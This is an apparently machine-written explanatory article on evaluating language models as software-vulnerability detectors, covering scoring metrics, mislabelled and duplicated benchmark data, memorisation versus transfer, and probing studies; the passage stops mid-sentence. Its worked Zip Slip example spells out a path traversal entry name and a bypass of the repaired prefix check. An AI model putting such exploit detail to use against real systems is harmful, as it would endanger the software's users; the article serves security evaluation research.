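# How reliably language models detect software vulnerabilities from a plain prompt, and how evaluators rule out memorised cases

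## Background: vulnerabilities, their public records and zero-shot prompting

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that an attacker can use to break the program's security, for example to steal data or take over the machine that runs it. People have long searched for vulnerabilities by reading code and running specialised tools on it. In recent years researchers have also asked large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text and source code, whether a given piece of code contains a vulnerability. The whole request is often a single sentence. Some of the answers are right, but it is hard to tell how much a right answer shows about a model's ability, because most of the vulnerabilities that researchers use as test questions are public and the models learned from public text.

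### What a vulnerability leaves behind

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a typical vulnerability in C code that fetches message headers. The function nntp_fetch_headers calls a helper function to get memory for a list of messages. If the requested size is zero, the helper returns a null pointer, which does not point to any usable memory. nntp_fetch_headers then uses the list without checking for a null pointer, which can crash the program. The fix adds two lines that check for the null pointer and exit the function early.

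Whether such a defect counts as a vulnerability depends on its consequences. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, causing harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". If an attacker can cause the zero and crash the program, the defect harms availability and qualifies. If no attacker can reach that code, the same missing check is an ordinary bug. The function's code alone may therefore not be enough to classify the defect, which is a problem for any test that gives a model only the function.

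A vulnerability in an open-source project and its repair leave a lot of public text. The vulnerable code stays in the project's version history. The repair is added to that history as a commit, a recorded change that stores the old and new lines with a message from the developer. Developers usually explain the change in this message, though some deliberately keep security repairs vague. An authorised organisation then issues a CVE record, a public entry with its own identifier. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 2026, a record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose, and link to at least one other public page about it. That page must go online no later than the record, so a record that follows the rules is never the only public text on its vulnerability. Security firms, researchers and hobbyists often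 add their own write-ups, sometimes with working attack code.

For the type or cause, the rules recommend the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. One CWE class is path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder. Another is use after free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given back. The catalogue is a hierarchy, from ten broad "pillars" down to variants specific to one language or technology, and experts sometimes classify the same defect differently. *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares NIST's labels with those of the security firm VulnCheck. For the record CVE-2016-20054, VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting and NIST chose cross-site request forgery. A model that names one class when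 the answer key lists the other may therefore be only slightly wrong.

### How people searched before language models

Static analysis examines code without running it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts usually write rules that match known dangerous patterns, or that trace data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query. CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, stores a program as a relational database that analysts can query. The method scales well, but it needs someone to have written a rule that fits.

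A fuzzer runs the program on a huge number of generated inputs, often random variations on valid ones, and monitors it for crashes and other visible faults. Each finding comes with the input that caused it, so a developer can reproduce the fault. However, a fuzzer tests only the code that its inputs reach, and it can miss flaws that don't usually cause a crash, such as a missing permission check.

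A language model that reads a function and judges whether it is vulnerable resembles a static analysis tool, but it doesn't apply fixed rules. Its verdict comes without a crashing input or a matched rule as evidence, so somebody has to check it by other means.

### From pretraining to a one-sentence prompt

A language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining. A training program feeds the model text and code, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. This does not require anyone to label vulnerable functions, but public repositories contain many commit messages that serve much like labels, such as a message about a missing null check stored beside the lines that add the check. The training cutoff is the date after which the developers added nothing more to the training data.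 A model cannot have learned through training about a vulnerability that first became public after that date.

Two common ways to turn such a model into a vulnerability detector are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task, such as thousands of functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Prompting leaves the model unchanged and describes the task in the request. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the code.

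The instruction can be very short. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which covers 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025, gives "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No" as a typical zero-shot format. Researchers vary this by replacing "vulnerable" with "buggy" or "insecure", mentioning the programming language, or telling the model to act as a security expert. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing models on memory-related vulnerabilities, includes several zero-shot prompts. The first asks only whether the code contains a memory-related vulnerability, the second names the CWE class to look for, and another adds "Let's think step by step", which makes the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

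All of these prompts are zero-shot, though some reveal more about the flaw than others. A prompt that names use after free narrows what the model has to look for. The term "zero-shot" describes only the prompt, not the pretraining data, so a model can answer a zero-shot question about a function that appeared many times in its training data, alongside the repair and an article explaining the flaw.

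### Several tasks called detection

Papers use the word "detection" for tasks of very different difficulty. In by far the most common task, the model decides whether one piece of code, usually a single function, is vulnerable. Kaniewski and colleagues count 156 studies that use this task, 90 in which the model names the type of vulnerability, usually as a CWE class, and 27 in which it checks for one particular type (some studies appear in more than one count). In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) ran all three tasks on the same 834 samples from the Linux kernel and scored them separately. That seems right, because random guessing would be correct about half the time on a balanced yes-or-no test but only about one time in 74 when choosing among 74 classes.

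Locating the defect is harder still, because the answer has to identify the faulty method or line. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark for the Rust programming language, scores location separately from detection, with one score for the function and another for the line.

When a system searches a whole repository, nobody has picked out a suspicious function in advance. The system has to choose where to look among thousands of functions, follow calls between files, and produce a list of warnings. Li and colleagues left simple prompting methods out of their comparison of project-scale tools because researchers mostly test those methods on single functions, which doesn't produce a list of warnings for a whole project. A model can do well on single functions and still be of little use for searching a repository.

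Even with the task settled, evaluators must decide what counts as success, and their choice can affect the result for the null pointer in nntp_fetch_headers. The same function contains a second pointer that might also be null but is unrelated to the repair. Sun and colleagues observe that a detector that reports the second pointer and misses the first can still get full credit from a benchmark that checks whether a vulnerability exists, where it is, or which category it belongs to. Checking the detector's reasoning would catch the error, but a benchmark that accepts only one written-out chain of reasoning will also reject sound analyses that trace the fault in the opposite direction.

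The zero-size case is visible only in the helper function, so a model that receives nntp_fetch_headers alone cannot establish that the pointer can be null. If it answers "vulnerable", the benchmark marks it correct, even though the answer is at best a reasonable guess.

### Counting right and wrong answers

For a yes-or-no test, every function falls into one of four groups. Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions that the detector reports and FN the number that it misses. Let FP be the number of safe functions that it wrongly reports and TN the number that it correctly leaves alone. Then

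$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

The detection rate, which most papers call recall, is the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

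The detection rate and the false alarm rate each look at one kind of function only. Precision mixes the two kinds, and so it depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the test. Take a detector that reports 90% of vulnerable functions and 10% of safe ones, and run it on two sets of 1,000 functions:

| | 10 vulnerable, 990 safe | 500 vulnerable, 500 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 9 | 450 |
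| False alarms | 99 | 50 |
| Missed vulnerabilities | 1 | 50 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 90% |
| F1 score | 15% | 90% |

The detector is the same in both columns. It looks excellent on the balanced set, but on the set where vulnerabilities are rare, a developer who checks all 108 reports will find that 99 are false alarms. Raising precision to 90% on that set, while still finding the same nine vulnerabilities, would require cutting the false alarms from 99 to one, which means lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.1%.

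Published datasets differ in their share of vulnerable samples, which Kaniewski and colleagues list. The share is 48% in Devign, the dataset that the reviewed studies used most, and 4.5% in Big-Vul, the second most used. The detector from the table would have a precision of about 89% on Devign and 30% on Big-Vul, so precision figures from different datasets are of little use for comparing detectors unless the share of vulnerable code is reported with them.

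A detector can also get a misleadingly high summary score without analysing the code. One that always answers "vulnerable" has an F1 score of 67% on a balanced set, with a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%. One that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time on the set with ten vulnerabilities. Both are extreme cases of directional bias, a tendency towards one answer whatever the code.

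Real projects resemble the left-hand column more than the right. Li and colleagues ran eleven tools, some with language models inside and some without, on 24 active open-source projects or modules. They examined a sample of 6,442 warnings and sorted the 5,896 false ones, roughly nine in ten, by cause. The tools varied widely. For the best, false reports made up about 9% of the sampled warnings in C and C++ and 32% in Java. The pooled figure also gives more weight to the tools that produce the most warnings. Still, it is far higher than a balanced test of single functions would suggest.

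### Where the test questions come from

Using any of these formulas requires knowing which functions are vulnerable, and the easiest way to find out is from public records. Wang and colleagues wrote software that searches public databases for CVE records and keeps those with a description, a CWE class, a code repository and a repair commit. It then uses the commit to recover the vulnerable function and its repaired version. Big-Vul was also built from the CVE database, by following its entries to code changes on GitHub.

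The method can mislabel code because it tends to treat everything before a repair as vulnerable and everything after it as safe, although a single commit may also tidy up unrelated functions. A function with no CVE record may also contain a vulnerability that nobody has reported yet, so an apparent false alarm may be a correct detection.

The larger problem is that the public records used to write the test questions are also training data for the model. Pretraining data typically includes text such as the vulnerable function, its fix, the commit message and articles about the vulnerability. A correct answer may therefore come from memory of that case, from a surface pattern such as a suspicious function name, or from an analysis of what the code does, and a bare "yes" doesn't show which. Only the last two help with new code, and surface patterns do so unreliably. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes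 a system for finding vulnerabilities with language models, warns that high accuracy on the standard security benchmarks may reflect memorisation. It cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on the rest. That figure is a maximum from related tasks and may not apply to vulnerability detection. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no measurable advantage from contamination (the presence of test cases in the training data) in their Linux kernel samples.

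Testing on private code would be one way to avoid memorised cases, but companies seldom share it. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, two used a closed-source industrial dataset. New vulnerabilities are much easier to obtain. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports 97,664 CVE records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The article cites a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the new records to searches with AI. Wang and colleagues therefore use only test data published after the cutoff of the model under test. Evaluators must keep replacing this data, though, because each new record is public from the day it appears and can enter the next model's training data.

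## How knowledge of past defects can apply to new code

A model that has never read about a particular vulnerability may still have learned from thousands of earlier ones what such defects look like and why they are dangerous.

### What training could teach

Pretraining can teach a model to connect descriptions with code. For example, a repository might contain a commit with the message "Reject archive entries that leave the output folder", followed by the changed lines. A model that connects this message with a check on file paths will predict the added lines better than one that does not, so training strengthens the connection. An article that shows a vulnerable function and then explains the flaw can teach the reverse connection, from code to description.

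Commits also show typical repairs. Developers usually fix a missing null check by adding one, and a database query built from raw user input by passing the input as a parameter. A model trained on many such repairs may detect when new code lacks the lines that usually appear at that point.

Much of the useful training text never mentions security. Tests pair a function call with its expected result, documentation describes what a function returns, and bug reports pair an input with a crash. A model can learn from such text that the path `a/../b` means the same as `b` because `..` moves up one folder, which it must know to understand path traversal.

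Training rewards better prediction, whether the model memorises text or learns general rules. Memorising works well for an article that hundreds of sites have copied, but a general rule covers more cases with less storage when the data contains thousands of slightly different null pointer repairs. A large model can do both, and it may memorise a text about a famous vulnerability while also learning a small part of a general rule from it.

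### From an instruction to a verdict

The question "Is the following code vulnerable?" affects which parts of the model's existing knowledge influence the answer, though it adds no security knowledge itself. The question and the code form one sequence, and at each layer the model combines the information at a token with information from earlier tokens. A question placed before the code can therefore influence how the model processes every line. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports a related effect, in which classifiers that read a model's internal state detected vulnerable code more accurately when the prompt also contained solved examples.

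After the last token of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, researchers sometimes use these probabilities directly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If a repair lowers the score for "yes" from 0.8 to 0.7, the model has responded to the repair, but "yes" is still the more likely answer. This seems to happen often. Wiryadi (2026) gave five open models real vulnerable functions and their repaired versions in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. The models wrote the same word for both versions in 72–97% of cases, although the probabilities differed.

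A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use its earlier steps, because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. For example, once it has written that a file name comes from an untrusted archive, it can look for a check on that name.

Most models are also further trained to follow instructions, which seems to help. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) took the share of vulnerable-patched pairs that a model labelled correctly and subtracted the share it labelled exactly backwards. Random guessing scores zero on average. Qwen3-8B scored −0.02 without instruction training and 0.12 with it. This is only one model, and the later training may also have taught it new things about code.

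### Three routes to the same answer

Zip Slip is a path traversal flaw in programs that unpack archives. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, print one instance, CVE-2018-1002201, from a Java class named ZipUtil. In simplified form, its method `process` handles each archive entry like this:

```
name = entry name without its top-level folder
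file = outputDir + "/" + name
   [repair: stop if name contains ".." and file is outside outputDir]
write the entry's contents to file
```

Without the line in brackets, an attacker can choose where the file goes. Suppose the program unpacks into `/srv/site/uploads`, and the archive contains an entry named `app/../../start.sh`. The method removes `app` and joins the rest to the output folder, which gives `/srv/site/uploads/../../start.sh`. Each `..` moves up one folder, so the program writes to `/srv/start.sh`, possibly overwriting a script that the server runs.

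Dozono and colleagues gave each model the complete files that the repair later changed, and prompted it to act as a security expert and list the methods that needed fixing. Their models did worse on a company's private code than on public code like this. The answer key for this case contains only `process`, and a model could arrive at it in three ways.

The model could have memorised the case. The class name, the package name and an unusual error message about archives with "multiple roots" all identify the public project. If the model has learned to associate these details with the CVE record, it can name the vulnerable method without examining how that method builds the path.

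A model could also react to a surface pattern. Code that takes a name from a `ZipEntry` and then creates a file probably appears in many articles about Zip Slip, so "vulnerable" is a good guess whenever the two occur together. The model would make the same guess even if another method had already checked the name. Models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities may also rely on such shortcuts, since *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that their performance depends heavily on the make-up of their training data.

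A model could instead analyse what the code does. For a program that extracts archives, it could reason that the archive's author chooses the entry name, that the name becomes part of a path, that two dots in a path move up a folder, and that nothing stops the program from writing there. This argument holds regardless of who wrote the code or what the variables are called.

The routes predict different results when the test changes:

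| Change to the test | Memorised case | Surface pattern | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer repairs the flaw | Probably still "vulnerable", unless the model also remembers the repair | Still "vulnerable", unless the new check is itself a familiar sign of safety | Changes to "safe" if the repair works |
| Someone renames the classes, methods and variables | Likely to fail if the names identified the case | Fails if the pattern was a changed name, survives if it was a library call | Same answer |
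| The code is private | Fails, unless the code is a copy of public code | Works if the code uses familiar libraries and habits | Works if the model has the necessary context |
| Disclosure came after the training cutoff | Fails, because no report was available to remember | Works if the flaw looks like earlier ones | Works |

A model can succeed after the last two changes by relying on surface patterns, just as it can by analysing the code. A test on private or recent code can therefore rule out memory of a published case, but a model may pass it without understanding the program. Testing the model on the repaired version is a better way to check for reliance on surface patterns, ideally with a vulnerability that the model can't have read about. Even when a vulnerability is disclosed late, the vulnerable function may have been public for years, and a model may have learned its text well without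 learning that it contains a flaw.

The check added by the Zip Slip repair compares paths as text and accepts a file if its path begins with the output folder's path. An entry named `app/../uploads-old/start.sh` ends up in `/srv/site/uploads-old`, which passes the check because it begins with `/srv/site/uploads`. This hole is much smaller than the original, since the attacker can only reach neighbouring folders whose names start the same way. A model that relies on a memorised fix, or on the mere presence of a path check, would classify the repaired method as safe. If it worked through the comparison instead, it would report the gap, but a benchmark that labels all repaired code as safe would count that report as a false alarm.

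### Why the routes mix

A model can use a surface pattern to decide where to look and then analyse the code there. In a February 2026 post for the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe three previously unreported flaws that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 found. The model could run programs and use standard analysis tools, so it did not find these flaws by reading code alone.

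In OpenSC, which handles smart card data, the model searched for function calls that are often vulnerable and found several consecutive calls to `strcat`. This C function joins two pieces of text without checking whether the result fits in the available memory. Many `strcat` calls are safe, so to show that this code was vulnerable, the model also had to work out that the joined text could be too long for its buffer.

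The model found the flaw in GhostScript, a program for PostScript and PDF files, by reading the project's commit history. It found a security fix there and looked for other places that called the same function but still lacked the protection. It learned about the earlier defect during the search, so its training need not have included that commit. It did need to know from training that developers often fix a mistake in one place and leave it in another.

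CGIF, a library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but GIF's compression method, LZW, builds a table of limited size and inserts an extra code when the table is full. An attacker can use this to make the output larger than the input and overflow the buffer. The model may well have learned how LZW works from public descriptions, but nobody had reported the flaw in CGIF.

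To sort these examples, it helps to distinguish a single case, which has its own CVE record, from a CWE class. If a model finds a Zip Slip flaw in code that a company wrote last week, it has no published answer to reproduce, so it has applied what it learned about the class. This is transfer even if the model learned about the class from CVE-2018-1002201. A human reviewer who read about Zip Slip years ago and now checks every archive reader for it does the same thing.

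Copied code is a borderline case. If the company had pasted ZipUtil into its product, a model might recognise the public original, and a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model can find vulnerabilities in code the company wrote itself.

### Evidence from inside models

Some researchers have examined training data or a model's internal computations to learn whether it recalls an answer or applies a general method. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents influenced two models' answers, using 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining data. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly separate sets of documents. But on three simple mathematical tasks, the same document often had a similar influence on different questions within a task, and the most influential documents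 often demonstrated a method with formulae or code. By analogy, remembering a Zip Slip case would depend on documents about that case, while analysing new archive-handling code would draw on general material about paths and files. No published study seems to have tested this for vulnerability verdicts.

Several studies have used probes instead. As a model processes code, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers while the language model stays unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label.

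*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example of one class than to a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.88 for telling two CWE classes apart, but the best result for telling vulnerable code from repaired code was only 0.65. The 0.88 is less impressive than it looks because the probes for CWE classes used only vulnerable functions, and code that builds database queries differs from code that copies memory whether or not either is safe.

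The activations were much more informative when the researchers compared each function with its own repair. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the vulnerable functions ($\bar{v}$) and of the repaired ones ($\bar{s}$) and computed the direction from one average to the other:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{v} - \bar{s}}{\lVert \bar{v} - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

At most layers, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the safe one in 87–88% of new pairs, meaning that $(v_i - s_i)\cdot\hat{d} > 0$, where $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the two versions' activations. The two results are compatible because functions differ far more from one another than from their own repairs. Suppose one function scores 9 before its repair and 8 after it, and another scores 4 before and 3 after. The vulnerable version scores higher both times, but no single threshold separates the vulnerable versions from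 the safe ones. A developer who asks about a single new function has no repaired version to compare it with, so the weaker result applies.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's dataset, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a probe could do well by responding only to length. They therefore tested their probes on 564 pairs whose two versions had nearly the same length. Across 67 models, the probes ordered a median of 78% of these pairs correctly, against 64% for a simple classifier based on how often each code token occurs. On 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probes therefore seem to respond to the kind of code that repairs add. In ZipUtil this would be the path check, which is relevant, but a probe of this kind might respond just as strongly to a check that does nothing. Melo and colleagues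 acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general.

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from Wiryadi, who trained probes on Python functions from four CWE classes: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities from other classes, each fixed by changing one function. The probes scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61–67% of cases, depending on the model. The effect was small but statistically significant for all five models, which suggests that the models' activations contain something common to different weaknesses. Preliminary tests on classes that occur mainly in C and C++ gave chance-level results.

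*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) tests its probes on the harder task of labelling each function separately. On the test set of PrimeVul, a public benchmark of C and C++ functions, the best result from a single model was 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In cross-validation, accuracy dropped by only 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points when the training and test functions came from different projects, so most of what the probes learned applied across projects. Accuracy was about six points lower on the PrimeVul test set, which contains newer code, than in cross-validation.

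These results don't rule out memorisation, because the test cases were new to the probes but may have been in the language models' pretraining data. Lbath and Amini have yet to test vulnerabilities disclosed after their models' training cutoffs. Some evidence suggests that memorisation plays a limited role. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found no PrimeVul-related content in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, although developers may train models on other data. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) found that eight open code models gained little from memorisation on CVEFixes, a dataset of repaired vulnerabilities.

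A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. In six models that Cichoń and Dmitruk examined more closely, the written verdicts put pairs in the right order only 50–57% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. On the PrimeVul test set, Lbath and Amini's probes were 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than the models' direct answers to the same prompt. Some of the information in the activations evidently doesn't reach the answer. To find out which information affects the answer, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

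In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, classifies C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. They first examined its attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. The five heads that differed most between vulnerable and safe code all focused more sharply on the safe code. They concluded that the model detects signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when it detects none.

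The researchers then disabled parts of the model and retested it on functions it had classified correctly. Replacing the activations of layer 11 with their averages cut the detection rate from 100% to 6%, and silencing 20 neurons in layer 7 cut it to about half. These parts of the model affect its classifications, although disabling a whole layer may also damage abilities unrelated to security.

However, the results fit the proposed explanation poorly. If the model answers "vulnerable" because it finds no signs of safety, disabling a head that detects those signs should make it call more safe code vulnerable. With one of the five heads disabled, the model instead missed 38% of the vulnerable functions and still recognised 95% of the safe ones. The study locates parts of one small model that affect its answers, but it is still uncertain what those parts detect.

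### Where recent models' security skills came from

Much larger models have become far better at finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to general ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train this general-purpose model to have its security skills, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

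Better coding, reasoning and autonomy could each help a model find a flaw like Zip Slip. A model that is better at code is more likely to know exactly what a path function returns, and one that is better at reasoning can follow an entry name through several methods. A more autonomous model can build a malicious archive, run the program and see where the file ends up. A model that only reads code and answers a question cannot run this kind of test.

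Later releases fit this account. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks, whose security skills probably reflect general gains. In its announcement, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that it intentionally avoided such training. It adds that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5, a model with more specialised access, at finding vulnerabilities but remains substantially behind at exploiting them.

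Some evidence suggests that security skills are partly separable from general ability. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing these skills while training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The company described that model's cyber capabilities as less advanced than those of Mythos, but this doesn't show how much of the difference came from the experiment.

All of this is the developer's own account, and it doesn't establish how much the models rely on published vulnerabilities. Even without explicit security training, a model's pretraining data may include many CVE records, repair commits and articles. General improvements could make the model better at using this material without removing its need for it. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without any text about vulnerabilities, and compare how well they find vulnerabilities in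 new code.

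## Benchmarks that pair vulnerable code with its repair

Benchmarks that pair vulnerable functions with their patched versions test whether a model changes its verdict once a developer repairs the flaw. It should, if the flaw was the reason it called the function vulnerable. Most earlier datasets were poorly suited to this test because many of their labels were wrong and many of their samples were duplicates.

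### Wrong labels and copied functions

Big-Vul, CVEFixes and several similar datasets label the old version of every function that a repair commit changed as vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked how often such labels were right. They drew 50 "vulnerable" functions at random from a dataset. Three of the researchers read the code before and after the commit, the developers' discussion and the CVE record, and then voted. In Devign, only 24% of the functions were actually vulnerable. The paper cites an earlier check by another team that found 25% for Big-Vul, 52% for CVEFixes and 60% for DiverseVul. A sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so even the upper estimate for Devign is only about 36%.

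A mislabelled function might be in a commit because a developer had changed a caller to match the repaired function, or adjusted the spacing of nearby code. Sometimes the vulnerability arose only from the interaction of several functions, so no single function could be called vulnerable on its own. For Devign, the people recruited to pick out security-related commits also picked many that did not fix a vulnerability.

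Duplicates also inflated scores. In CVEFixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions appeared word for word in the training set. DiverseVul's builders had removed duplicates, but 3.3% remained because their check missed copies that differed only in spacing. Random splitting made this worse, since a model could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

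In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) merged seven datasets and cut 304,726 pairs to 100,745 by removing duplicates and contradictions. Most of the loss came from Big-Vul, where 177,842 pairs had identical code on both sides. This is less serious than it looks, because Big-Vul contains roughly that many functions labelled safe, so these pairs are probably functions that the commits never touched. However, more than half of the pairs in CVEFixes were duplicates, and across the seven datasets, 973 pairs had a vulnerable version that appeared elsewhere as repaired code.

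Detectors trained and tested on such data looked far better than they were. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul. It reached an F1 score of 68% on Big-Vul's own test functions but 3% on PrimeVul, the cleaner dataset they built. The model flagged fewer than 2% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test pairs, so little of the drop is due to vulnerabilities being rarer in PrimeVul (under 3% of test functions), which tends to lower F1.

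UniXcoder, a smaller model also fine-tuned on Big-Vul, failed in the opposite direction by flagging too many functions as vulnerable. Its accuracy was 77.6% on held-out Big-Vul functions but 51.9% on BenchVul, the independent test set from Li and colleagues. It flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions with a precision of 51%, close to what a program that always answers "vulnerable" would get. Both models are small and fine-tuned, so their results are weak evidence of how well a large model detects vulnerabilities from a prompt. They do show that a test set with the same faults as the training set can greatly overstate a model's accuracy.

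PrimeVul uses stricter labelling rules. It labels a function as vulnerable only if it is the only function changed by the fixing commit, or if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names either the function or its file. If the description names only the file, the function must be the only one in that file that the commit changed. Manual checks found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, with the most recent code in the test set.

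BenchVul followed a year later, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of the 25 CWE classes on a published list of the most dangerous weaknesses. A pair qualifies only if a reader can understand the flaw from the function alone. Seven researchers checked 275 of the pairs and accepted 253, or 92%. Where real examples were scarce, one language model wrote some and another checked them. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4% after the team added artificial examples to an already cleaned training set. The same generator had produced part of the test, so some of that gain may come from learning the generator's style.

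### What a pair measures

PrimeVul also introduced the scoring that most later pair benchmarks use. Ding and colleagues matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions wherever the two shared at least 80% of their text, which gave 5,480 pairs. A model classifies each version separately, with no indication that the other exists. It can label both correctly, label both vulnerable, label both safe, or reverse the two labels.

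As with the Zip Slip repair, a model that relies on a familiar name or surface pattern tends to give the same answer for the vulnerable and repaired versions, and so fails the pair. It can still pass if it has also memorised the repair or treats any added check as a sign of safety.

Suppose a model always answers. Let $C$ be the share of pairs with both answers correct, $V$ the share with both versions flagged and $R$ the share reversed. The model flags the vulnerable version in the pairs counted by $C$ and $V$, and the repaired version in those counted by $V$ and $R$, so

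$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} = (C + V) - (V + R) = C - R$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C - R}{2}$$

When a model flags both versions in a pair, it is right about the vulnerable one and wrong about the repaired one. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything therefore has an accuracy of 50% and gets no pair entirely right.

| | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
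|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4 on PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |

The GPT-4 row shows the best result that Ding and colleagues got from any OpenAI model, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 got about 73 of the 564 pairs right and 47 backwards, calling the repaired version vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe. It gave both versions the same answer in the rest, nearly four pairs out of five. Ding and colleagues concluded that it did no better than random guessing, because guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, about twice as many as GPT-4 did. But guessing would also get as many pairs backwards as right. A split at least as uneven as GPT-4's would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the model probably did respond to some of the repairs.

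Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that a model that flags any function with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the code, will on average get $p(1-p)$ of its pairs right and reverse the same share, flagging only the repaired version. The share it gets right is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it reaches 25%, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models they tested achieved. Their own score therefore subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, so a model that guesses this way scores zero for any $p$.

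### CWE-Trace: accuracy near 50% from opposite habits

CWE-Trace, which Zibaeirad and Vieira published in June 2026, applies the pair test to the Linux kernel. They began with 1,020 samples from kernel commits. Two reviewers removed edits to documentation and tests, cases whose context they could not recover, and classes with a single example. That left 834 samples, a vulnerable and a patched version for each of 417 CVE records, across 74 CWE classes.

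When a flaw spans several functions, the sample includes all of them, along with the definitions a reader needs. In CVE-2024-41010, for instance, the networking code sets a flag in a way that looks harmless. Only the header file shows that the flag can hold just "true" or "false". Because the flag can't count the users of a piece of memory, as it should, the memory can be freed too early.

The evaluation covered eight models without further training. Each received every sample twice, once with an open question and once with a CWE class to check for. Declining to answer counted as an error. Six models scored between 49% and 52.1%. The other two, StarCoder2 and Qwen3-4B, scored lower, partly because they often declined. The best score, 52.1%, came from CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data ends around September 2022. Luck could account for that lead, since a rough calculation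 suggests that the best of eight models guessing on this many samples would typically score around 52%.

The models were far from alike, however. To describe how they differed, Zibaeirad and Vieira define an index of directional bias as the accuracy on vulnerable code minus the accuracy on patched code:

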